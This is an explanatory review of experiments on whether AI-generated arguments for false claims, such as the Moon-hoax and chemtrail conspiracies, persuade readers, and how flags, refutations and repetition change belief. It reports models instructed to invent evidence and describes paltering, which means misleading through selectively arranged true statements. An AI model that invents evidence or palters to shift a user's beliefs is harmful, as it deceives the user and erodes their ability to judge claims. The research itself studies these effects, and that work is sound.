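# Do AI-Generated Arguments for False Claims Inoculate Readers or Persuade Them?

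## What a flagged argument for a false claim contains, and how its effect is measured

People ask AI chatbots to argue for *discredited claims*, which are factual claims that the available evidence shows to be false. The person asking may be a student preparing for a debate or someone who half believes the claim. Models often write the argument and attach a warning or a rebuttal. It is not obvious whether the warning or rebuttal leaves readers better able to resist the claim than before, or whether the argument persuades them.

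Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best case that NASA, the American space agency, faked the Moon landings. The model opens with a notice that the landings took place and that what follows is a persuasive exercise written at the user's request. It then argues that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, that the astronauts' photographs show a black sky without stars, and that shadows in some of the pictures run at different angles, as they would under several studio lamps. After the argument, the model explains what is wrong with it. A camera set for bright, sunlit ground uses too short an exposure to record stars, and uneven ground and perspective make parallel shadows look crooked. The model also explains that a motive for fraud, such as winning the race with the Soviet Union, is not evidence that anyone committed it.

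### The parts of the text

This reply has four parts. The *repeated claim*, that NASA faked the landings, appears in both the argument and the refutation. The *argument* is the reasons given for believing the claim. The *flag* is the opening notice, and the *attached refutation* is the explanation at the end.

The parts may push belief in different directions. Repetition alone tends to make a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The argument supplies reasons, some of them new to the reader. Someone who never looked for stars in the photographs, for instance, will look now. The flag gives grounds for discounting those reasons and the refutation answers them, so both should lower belief, at least in readers who do not skip them. Nobody can work out the net effect by reasoning alone, so experimenters try to separate the parts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*,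 for example, describes an experiment in which one group read vaccine myths labelled as myths, without the facts that would explain the error. That group received the claim and a flag but no refutation.

A *flag* is any notice attached to a text that its claim is false, that someone wrote it to persuade, or that an AI wrote it. Knowing that an AI wrote a text leaves open whether its claim is true, and knowing that it was written to persuade is only slightly more informative, since people also argue for true claims.

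The argument in the example is a *steelman*, the opposite of a straw man. Word Spy's entry *steel man*, with quotations from 2011 and 2012, defines it as the strongest version of an opponent's argument, particularly one that improves on the original. In *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professor distinguishes steelmanning from the older practice of reading others charitably. A charitable reading is limited to what a particular person said or could have meant, whereas a steelman only has to be the best argument available. The professor sets exams in which students write both sides of a case and their grade depends on the worse of the two.

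For a discredited claim, the definition of a steelman needs the word "honest". From here on, the term means the strongest honest case for a position, usually written by someone who does not hold it. Much of the experimental evidence concerns arguments that were not held to this standard. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models in three of their four experiments to build the most compelling case for a conspiracy theory and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The Moon text barely meets the standard, since every factual statement in its argument is true but the argument invites the reader to infer something false.

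An argument is *self-undermining* if it shows the reader why it fails. The Moon text does this with an explicit refutation, which even a reader who knows nothing about cameras can follow. A writer can also leave the flaws visible in the argument itself. For example, the model could write, without a refutation, that anyone can see stars from a dark field on Earth, that the astronauts' pictures show none, and that the pictures must therefore come from a studio. A reader who has photographed a friend under a streetlamp and got a plain black sky will notice that a camera can miss stars the eye can see. A reader who doesn't notice this sees only an argument for the false claim. Unlike an attached refutation, visible flaws can't be cropped out when someone copies the text. But a person building the strongest case repairs whatever weak steps honesty allows, so a good steelman will usually need an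 attached refutation to be self-undermining.

### Belief now and resistance later

Discussions of this subject often confuse two outcomes. One is belief in the claim just after reading the argument. The other is resistance to a later attempt at persuasion. To measure resistance, the researcher waits, shows the reader a new piece of advocacy, such as a slick video claiming the Moon landings were faked, and records how much the reader's belief changes.

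A reader's belief just after reading can differ from her resistance to later persuasion. One reader might finish the Moon text slightly more doubtful about the landings than before, because she had never thought about the missing stars in the photographs, yet reject the video a week later because she now knows about exposure times. Another might finish it sure that the landings happened, but only because she trusts the model, and be unable to answer the video.

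Inoculation research tests whether a weakened and refuted argument builds resistance to a stronger one, and it mostly measures that later resistance. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* is typical. Its outcomes include how well people recognised manipulation techniques in content they saw afterwards and how willing they were to share it. Some of that content was harmless, so that viewers who had become suspicious of everything would not be counted as better at telling true from false.

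Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure belief immediately after the conversation. Costello and colleagues asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it. Participants then discussed it with a model that argued either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"), and rated their belief again straight afterward. A few studies also measure how receptive people are to similar claims later. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people whom a model had talked out of conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump were later less receptive to such theories about the second attempt. The evidence for this carry-over was much weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect. The model also argued only against the theories, so the result doesn't show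 what effect arguing for them would have had.

A finding from one literature therefore does not answer the other's question. Even if refuted arguments help people resist later propaganda, a chatbot's argument that the Moon landings were faked may still increase belief in that claim on the day people read it.

Neither outcome is a measure of behaviour. Misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025).

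Researchers can measure belief directly or indirectly. Asking people whether a claim is true exposes them to it, which spoils the comparison with people who have never seen it. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) therefore asked indirect questions first, such as whether Facebook is investing in inoffensive language on its platform, which people should answer differently if they believe a related false claim. In their first experiment, people who had seen only fact-checks a week earlier gave indirect answers more in line with the false claims than people who had seen nothing (5.40 against 5.06 on a scale from 0 to 10), while the two groups' direct ratings were practically identical (4.39 and 4.38). The difference on the indirect questions did not recur in two further experiments. The effect of AI debunking seems to depend less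 on how belief is measured. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the effect held when the researchers changed their measure of belief, and also when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue.

### Compared with what?

Whether a text raised or lowered belief depends on the comparison, and there are at least four to choose from: the reader's own earlier belief, or the beliefs of people who never encountered the claim, people who read only the argument, or people who read only the refutation. The invented figures below show why the choice matters. Four groups of similar readers rate the statement that NASA faked the moon landings from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), once before reading and once a week later. During that week, television covers a new lunar mission and shows pictures of the old landing sites.

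| What the group read | Belief before | Belief a week later | The full text compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text (argument, flag, refutation) | 20 | 17 | 3 points below its readers' own earlier belief |
| An unrelated text | 20 | 15 | 2 points higher |
| Argument only | 20 | 32 | 15 points lower |
| Refutation only | 20 | 10 | 7 points higher |

The full text did slight harm compared with an unrelated text. Its readers ended at 17, believing the hoax a little less than they had at the start, but the television coverage lowered belief in everyone, and readers of the unrelated text ended lower still. Readers of the full text also ended higher than readers of the refutation alone, but much lower than readers of the bare argument.

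The right comparison depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to mention the claim at all needs a comparison with the group that read about something else. If the argument will circulate anyway, a comparison with the argument alone is more useful, because it shows what the flag and the refutation add. A developer deciding whether a model should write the argument or only explain why the claim is false needs a comparison with the refutation alone. Almost everyone has heard of a claim as famous as the Moon hoax, so a group that reads an unrelated text has to stand in for people who haven't. Ecker and colleagues came closer to testing people new to a claim by having 91 people rate 48 claims for familiarity and choosing twelve obscure ones, including the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn.

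Real results depend on the baseline in the same way. In the first experiment of Costello and colleagues, belief rose by 13.6 points on average after a model argued for the conspiracy theory. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and a second model rebutted its false statements. Belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level, so the correction more than reversed the increase. But participants randomly assigned to a debunking model instead ended 12.1 points below their starting belief. Compared with that group, those who heard the argument and then the correction were left roughly 6 points more inclined to believe. The gap was wider in the second experiment, where belief fell by 3.2 points after the argument and correction and by 12.9 points after debunking alone. The comparison is rough because the correcting model had to rebut particular false statements,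 while the debunking model could attack the theory as a whole.

Ecker and colleagues ran all the comparison groups side by side, but they used one-sentence claims instead of arguments, and their fact-checks were flags rather than refutations, consisting only of the claim and the word "FALSE". In their second experiment, people who had seen both the claims and the fact-checks rated the false claims at 3.82 out of 10 a week later. This was clearly lower than the 5.06 from people who had seen only the claims. People who had seen neither gave a rating of 4.29, but the difference from 3.82 was too small to count as reliable after correction for the number of tests. People who had seen only the fact-checks gave 3.99, so here, unlike in the invented table, also seeing the claim separately did no visible harm.

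A before-and-after comparison can make a harmless correction look as if it had strengthened a belief, through regression to the mean. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, point out that people who happen to give an unusually low rating the first time tend to give a higher one the second time, because part of the first rating was chance. Noisy measures make the problem worse. In their review, 37 per cent of single-question measures showed such a backfire, against 8 per cent of those that combined several questions. They favour rating belief before and after and randomly assigning some participants to a control text. Costello and colleagues had no such control group, because earlier work with the same method had found almost no change in people who talked with the model about something else.

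### Points and effect sizes

Points on a 0–100 scale are easy to interpret. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the average participant started at about 55, just above "uncertain", and a rise of 13.6 points takes them to about 68. But an average hides how the change is distributed. An average change of ten points may mean that everyone moved by ten or that one person in ten moved by a hundred.

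Other researchers use scales of seven or eleven steps, and to compare results across scales they divide by the spread of the ratings:

*d* = (difference between two means) ÷ (standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how far individual ratings typically lie from their average. A *d* of 0.5 therefore means that the average moved by half that distance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' *g* is *d* corrected for small samples. It is about 4 per cent smaller than *d* with 20 participants split between two groups, and practically equal to it with a thousand.

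Dividing by the standard deviation can mislead when a study admits only some kinds of people. The 13.6-point change corresponds to a *g* of 1.19, which looks very large, but this implies a standard deviation of only about 11.4 points. The standard deviation was that small because the researchers accepted only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. If the sample had included firm believers and firm sceptics, with a standard deviation of, say, 30 points, the same change would have given a *g* of about 0.45. Points are therefore often safer to compare when two studies use the same scale. The restriction also means that the result describes only people who were unsure of a theory. A reader who starts out rating the Moon hoax at 2 has almost no room to show protection on this scale, but plenty to show harm.

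Some papers report another variant, *d*<sub>z</sub>, which divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. It therefore depends as much on how uniform the shift was as on how large it was. If half the readers of the Moon text moved up by one point and the other half by three, the average change would be two points and the standard deviation of the changes one point. *d*<sub>z</sub> would then be 2, even though hardly anyone would notice a two-point shift on the slider.

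## How far AI arguments for false claims persuade

Researchers have tested AI arguments for false claims more thoroughly on their own than with a flag and a refutation. In four experiments by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 Americans knew they were talking to an AI assistant but learned only afterwards that it might have misled them. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the conspiracy theories they chose to discuss as false and 2 per cent as true.

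### How far undecided people moved

One participant in the second experiment began 49 per cent confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed and made up evidence for the theory. The participant soon wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power, and ended the conversation 99 per cent confident. Few people moved that far. The table gives the averages for the first three experiments, with changes in points on the 0–100 belief scale.

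| Experiment | Model and instruction | People | Belief after the case for the theory | Belief after the case against it | False statements in the case for | False statements in the case against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, free to invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
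| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate statements only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

A statement counts as false here if another AI model, which could search the web, scored its accuracy below 40 out of 100.

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief by about as much as it lowered it, and the small differences were well within what chance could produce. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made hardly any difference. The standard model tried to persuade people of the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was assigned to do so, the same share as the model without safeguards.

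The size of the changes varied in ways the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small shifts. Many people who heard them seem to have concluded that the theory might have some truth to it, while a smaller number of those who heard the case against their theory dropped it almost completely. An exploratory analysis also found that belief in other conspiracy theories, not covered in the conversation, shifted in the same direction.

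Participants did not seem to notice that the case for the theory contained worse information. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, against 3.84 for the case against. They also rated it higher for new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale) and found the model more collaborative. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among those given the case for the theory, against 0.37 in the other group. The second experiment's ratings followed the same pattern. In one sentence about the pooled experiments, the paper reports better ratings for the debunking model, but this conflicts with its abstract and with the figures for both experiments. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued for one was supporting a view they already leaned towards. If so, readers' satisfaction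 with an argument is weak evidence that it is accurate.

All these figures describe undecided people immediately after a conversation. There was no control group, but people were randomly assigned to hear the case for or against a theory, so the gap between the two groups, almost 26 points in the first experiment, is fairly secure. It is less certain how much of the gap came from the argument for the theory raising belief and how much from the argument against it lowering belief. The earlier evidence suggests that thinking about a theory for several minutes doesn't by itself make people more inclined to believe it. But if it did, by two points for everyone, the argument for the theory would have added 11.6 points and the argument against it would have removed 14.1.

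### Whether true claims have an advantage

Quiz questions are better suited than conspiracy theories to comparing arguments for true and false claims, because with conspiracy theories the true side is nearly always the sceptical one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten quiz questions and gave most of them a chat partner. The partner was either a person who earned money for persuading them or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

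Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. That gap overstates the truth's advantage, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70 per cent of the answers right. Compared with them, people were 12 points more accurate when Claude argued for right answers and 15 points less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy by about 8 points in either direction. In a second study, which included questions about conspiracy theories and finance, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8 points and lowered it by 17.5.

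These figures show how much a raw rate of agreement can exaggerate the advantage of true claims. They don't establish that false claims persuade better because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people who get 70 per cent right without help have more room to get worse than to improve.

More recent experiments with GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, found that arguments for true answers were little more persuasive than arguments for false ones, if at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last discussion was about a question the student felt very unsure of, and the model always argued against the student's answer. Students switched to the model's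 answer in 82 per cent of cases when that answer was false and 76 per cent when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance alone, given how unsure the students were.

Across all four of their experiments, true answers had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. This is probably because confident people more often know something they can check an argument against, while people who are guessing have to judge it by how it sounds. Costello and colleagues found that arguments for and against a theory were about equally persuasive to undecided people, but this may therefore not extend to people who know the subject well.

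People can learn to discount an unreliable model only if they have some way of finding out that it is wrong. In the first quiz study by Liu and colleagues, agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while agreement with its right answers did not fall reliably. Some quiz takers evidently knew enough to recognise an error, because they stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards they accepted Claude's answers 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent before.

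Jones and colleagues tested how learning the right answers affects whether participants accept a model's advice. With feedback after every conversation, participants accepted the advice of a consistently accurate model 67 per cent of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent. Even with feedback, students in the first experiment who had just seen the model give four wrong answers in a row accepted its fifth argument 61 per cent of the time, though they were less sure of their answer to that question than of their earlier answers. They noticed that the model was often wrong but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following an instruction to mislead them.

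Someone who asks a chatbot about a conspiracy theory usually gets no feedback. A general warning also doesn't seem to be enough to prevent persuasion. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, and Liu and colleagues warned theirs that a partner's input might not be helpful.

### Facts, true and false

Knowing why these conversations persuade would help predict which arguments for false claims are the most dangerous. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined this on a much larger scale. They had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with British adults, then compared the adults' opinions with those of a control group. The positions were political opinions, so the results do not directly show how well false factual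 claims persuade. But with 76,977 participants, the experiments were large enough to compare many possible causes of persuasion.

The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average. A user who asks for the best evidence for a false claim is therefore asking for the most persuasive kind of text.

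Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned strategies, not the number of claims, so something that varies with the number of claims, such as an air of expertise, might explain the effect instead. *Just the Facts*, a study of debunking, offers a more direct test. Debunking became much less effective when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, and none of their other changes had a credible effect. Scientific American also reports that chatbots arguing for election candidates persuaded less when they did not use evidence.

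The debunking experiment also casts doubt on the idea that more claims always persuade more. When the researchers asked for answers as short as possible, the model used about half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, yet it reduced belief about as much. Perhaps a few relevant facts are enough. But the two results may also be compatible. The shorter conversations contained roughly nine fewer claims, which at 0.3 points each would reduce the effect by less than three points. The researchers could easily have missed a difference that small, since the margin of uncertainty in another comparison from the same experiment was about four points in either direction.

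Asking for more facts made the models less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate. Telling it to use facts therefore gave people at least twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* suggests that a chatbot that has to supply very many facts eventually runs out of good ones and uses worse ones.

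In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert warns against concluding from this that inaccurate statements are themselves more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when told simply to use facts. This test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

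A steelman is usually a single text, not a conversation. In the British experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 9.0. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5, so with both models the message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. But in the debunking research, a single message worked as well as a dialogue, possibly because the researchers had tailored it to the person's own theory. A steelman written at a user's request can also be tailored to what that user finds plausible.

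Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change in opinion remained.

### Arguing with true statements only

In Costello and colleagues' third experiment, the model had to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory, even if the conspiracy had never happened. This constraint brings the experiment closer to an honest steelman. Arguments against the theory remained about as effective as before, but arguments for it raised belief by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment.

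The smaller rise was partly due to the 14.8 per cent of conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory but did not advocate it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the model had often opened in favour of the theory, then started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In these cases, trying to argue honestly revealed how little evidence there was for the theory.

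A rough calculation shows what happened in the other 85.2 per cent of conversations. If *x* is the average change in belief there, then

0.148 × (−14.4) + 0.852 × *x* = 4.55

and *x* is about 7.8 points. By this estimate, a little more than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.55 came from weaker arguments and the rest from conversations in which the model did not promote the theory. The split is approximate because the model probably balked at the flimsiest theories, which would have been hard to argue for in any case.

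The paper's first version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered only these three experiments. There, the researchers compared only theories that the truth-constrained model was willing to argue both for and against. The case for a theory moved people 3.2 points less than the case against it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 6.1. True claims had an advantage here, but it may have been very small. The 7.8 points are more informative than the 4.55 for deciding whether a model should write an honest steelman, because they measure what happens when the model actually writes one.

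Like the argument about the missing stars, a truth-constrained argument can mislead people with only true statements, a practice psychologists call *paltering*. A model arguing that NASA faked the Moon landings could correctly point out that the agency probably erased the original tapes of the first Moon walk. The reader may infer a cover-up if the model leaves out that NASA routinely reused tapes and that recordings of the television broadcast survive. Costello and colleagues describe similar methods in their experiment, such as emphasising suggestive facts, omitting context and placing true claims side by side to imply something false.

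They also compared conversations by average accuracy. In the most accurate quarter, arguments for the theory still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. In the first experiment, this was about the same as the average for all conversations. The comparison is not conclusive, since the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and a theory with many suggestive true facts in its favour may be easier to argue for. Still, these increases would be hard to explain if the arguments depended mainly on outright lies.

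If false statements add so little, it is unclear why banning them weakened the argument as much as it did. The effect of a ban may depend on how much true material is available. Political positions usually have plenty of true points in their favour, so inventing more adds little, whereas a theory about chemtrails has few. The instruction also required logical accuracy, so the model may have drawn weaker conclusions or added qualifications. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but if the qualifications caused most of the drop in persuasiveness, checking each factual statement would not be enough to make a steelman safe.

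Paltering is also difficult to correct, because a fact-checker who checks a misleading text statement by statement may find nothing false. An attached refutation has to supply what the argument left out and explain why the true statements don't support the conclusion. For example, a refutation can explain how camera exposure accounts for the missing stars in the Moon photographs.

### Models that refuse, and what people would post

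In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested several leading models on the remaining 1,272 participants, again under instructions that allowed invented evidence. They found no consistent advantage for the truth across these models, but GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused to promote the theory. Among the people it was supposed to persuade, belief in their theory fell by 14.0 points, about as much as when GPT-4o argued against theories in the earlier experiments. A brief refusal is unlikely to have had so large an effect, so GPT-5.2 presumably explained what was wrong with the theory.

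This shows that a developer can train a model that resists such a request even when the instructions permit lying. Participants rarely got to read an argument for a conspiracy theory by GPT-5.2, so the result doesn't show how persuasive its arguments would be. The fall of 14 points measures the effect of withholding the steelman and, most likely, giving the opposite case, so it doesn't show that a steelman protects its readers.

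Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a theory improved these posts considerably, while arguments for it changed them little. People apparently became more inclined to believe a theory without becoming much more willing to promote it in public. They may have worried about looking foolish, or felt that their suspicion was too weak to publish. If real posts follow the same pattern, an AI argument for a false claim will spread less through the people it persuades than the rise in their private belief suggests. But the posts were only an exercise, and people can still spread the argument itself by copying it.

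### What a correction undid

Costello and colleagues began their correction by telling participants that the model might have misled them, and had them answer questions to show that they understood this. A second model was then given the full transcript and told to rebut each false claim in detail. The participant who had become 99 per cent confident about chemtrails learned, among other things, that the trails behind aircraft are condensation, and ended up 10 per cent confident.

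After the correction, belief fell from its peak by an average of 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, more than reversing the rise both times. It also fell considerably in the third experiment, where the first model had made few false statements. So either the second model did more there than contradict invented evidence, or the admission that the first model had been misleading was enough to make people discount what it had said.

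The correction combined a flag with a refutation, so the experiments do not show how much each contributed. But the results are encouraging for replies in which a model argues for a false claim and then explains what is wrong with the argument, because people who had just become more convinced of a conspiracy theory did not hold on to that belief when they heard the other side.

A correction in an ordinary chatbot reply is likely to have less effect. Participants could not skip the notice, whereas a user can stop reading after the argument. The researchers also told participants that the first model had been misaligned or misleading, which gave them a reason to distrust everything it had said, and some may have lowered their ratings to avoid looking gullible. A chatbot that writes a steelman on request has not deceived the user, so there is no deception to disclose. Finally, participants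 gave their last rating immediately after the correction, when the refutation and the news that a model had misled them were still fresh.

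## What repeating a false claim does to belief

A chatbot that argues for the Moon hoax and then refutes it has to mention the hoax several times, and so does one that only explains why the hoax is false. Each mention may make the claim more believable through the illusory truth effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. If the effect were strong enough, a refutation could do harm by naming the claim. Experimenters can measure this effect separately from that of an argument by repeating a bare statement, which gives readers no reasons to believe it.

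### The standard experiment

Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, used a typical design. Students read 36 trivia claims, each for five seconds. Half were false, such as the claim that biking is the first event in a triathlon (swimming is). Three to six days later, the students saw the same 36 claims mixed with 36 new ones and rated each on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The effect is the difference between two averages:

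illusory truth effect = (average rating of repeated statements) − (average rating of new statements)

The researchers picked claims that people in an earlier test had called true between 35 and 65 per cent of the time, so that few students would know the answers. Each set of 36 claims was repeated for half the students and new to the other half, so the difference could not come from one set being more plausible. The design isolates the effect of repetition well, but it mostly shows that effect on claims people have no firm view about.

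### Why repetition makes statements seem true

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, describe *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information, as the more established of two main explanations for the effect. Someone who reads for the second time that a triathlon starts with biking needs slightly less effort to take it in, and may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Clearer print and stronger colour contrast also make statements seem truer. The effect can reverse when people have learned to associate ease with falsehood.

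The other explanation, the *referential theory*, is that reading a statement links concepts the person already has, such as cycling and the start of a triathlon. The next time the statement appears, it fits what the person remembers. Some researchers argue that for this to happen, a second statement must mean the same as the first, not just mention the same things.

The two explanations suggest different risks for a refutation. If ease of reading is all that matters, every mention of the Moon hoax makes it slightly more believable, whatever the surrounding text says. If links in memory matter, the effect may depend on how the reader stored the claim. Ye and colleagues suggest that a person who judges a statement false may store a link that makes it less believable. Their data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and both may be.

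Believing repeated statements can be reasonable. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which doing so makes beliefs more accurate, provided that the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. If this is why people believe repeated statements, they should rely less on repetition when they have reason to distrust the source.

### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants in total. The average effect of repetition was *g* = 0.37, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect.

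The figure of 0.37 includes a correction for small-study effects. Small experiments with unimpressive results often stay unpublished, so the small ones that are published tend to exaggerate the effect. There was good reason to suspect this bias here, since an earlier review had found that 96 per cent of studies of the illusory truth effect reported statistically significant results. The correction is uncertain because the results varied so much between studies.

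Repetition raised belief in both false statements (0.33) and true ones (0.46), with no reliable difference between them. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), perhaps because researchers chose headlines that resembled social media posts rather than ones people were unsure about. In earlier studies, repetition did not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements. One more mention of the Moon hoax therefore probably has little effect on someone who finds it absurd and more on someone who is undecided.

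Rewording the claim doesn't seem to prevent the effect, which was no smaller when the second statement was a paraphrase of the first. Phrasing the claim as a question may help. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that turning statements into questions greatly reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

The effect depended more on what people did or learned when they first encountered a statement. The table gives the average effect under different conditions. A negative number means people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

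| At first exposure | Average effect (*g*) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| People only read or heard the statements | 0.47 | 73 |
| People did a task unrelated to truth | 0.42 | 213 |
| People judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 | 78 |
| No general warning about false statements | 0.44 | 41 |
| General warning that some statements were false | 0.34 | 163 |
| No cue about whether a statement was true | 0.43 | 287 |
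| Cue that a statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |

These averages don't account for other differences between the studies. When Ye and colleagues did account for them, judging truth and cues of falsehood still had a clear effect, but general warnings did not.

### Judging truth at first sight

*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of repetition depends on the reader's task. In the first experiment, 527 people read statements about products from invented brands, some labelled as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. About a minute later, they rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, and repetition raised the ratings of statements labelled as advertising about as much as the rest. In a second experiment, when people first read each statement, they judged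 whether it was true, and this illusory truth effect disappeared.

The judgements seem to have helped even though the brands were invented and nobody could have known anything about them. But Jalbert and colleagues cite research in which judging truth protected people only from false claims they knew enough to reject. The short interval may explain the difference. According to Ye and colleagues, the benefit of an early truth judgement seems to wear off after about two days, and someone who only guessed that a claim was false has little besides that judgement to remember.

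A person who asks a chatbot for the best case that the Moon landings were fake may consider whether it is true while reading it, or may only want material for a debate. The experiments suggest that the person preparing for a debate is more susceptible to the effect of repetition.

### General warnings

A general warning tells people that some of what they are about to read is false, without saying which parts. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the illusory truth effect between studies with such a warning and studies without one, but experiments that tested warnings directly did find a difference. In three experiments, Jalbert and colleagues found that the effect was more than twice as large when they did not warn people in advance, and in the first of these the difference lasted three to six days. Warning people only when they were about to rate the claims had no detectable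 effect. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, also found that a warning reduced the effect, by lowering ratings of repeated statements while leaving ratings of new ones unchanged.

The direct tests are better evidence on this point. They compared people who did and did not get a warning in otherwise identical experiments, whereas the meta-analysis compared studies that also differed in many other ways. In addition, only 41 of the meta-analysis's 366 effect sizes clearly came from people who got no warning, and for 162 the papers did not make clear whether participants got one. Ye and colleagues suggest another reason for their result: asking people to judge truth already makes them wary, so a warning adds little.

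If warnings work, the average of 0.37 may understate the effect of repetition outside the laboratory, because many experiments tell participants that some statements are false and everyday sources of misinformation do not. A general warning doesn't identify which statements are false, so it can also make people doubt repeated statements that are true.

Navarrete and colleagues also placed unfamiliar statements among others that were either blatantly true or blatantly false. People found the unfamiliar statements more credible when the others were true, whether or not they had seen the unfamiliar ones before. The statements were unconnected trivia, but the result suggests an additional risk in arguments that surround a false claim with accurate facts, as a truth-constrained steelman does.

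### Cues that a particular claim is false

The flag attached to the Moon text marks one particular claim as false, so it is more like the cues in the meta-analysis that labeled statements false than like a general warning. Those cues more than canceled the effect of repetition: on average, people rated repeated statements that had carried one as slightly less true than statements they had never seen. The result varied greatly with the type of cue.

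| How people learned that the statement was false | Reported *g* | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "disputed by a third-party fact-checker" | 0.04 | 5 |
| Qualifying words, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Source, for example a voice that always makes false statements | −0.73 | 16 |
| Feedback immediately after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Feedback after all the statements | −1.12 | 7 |

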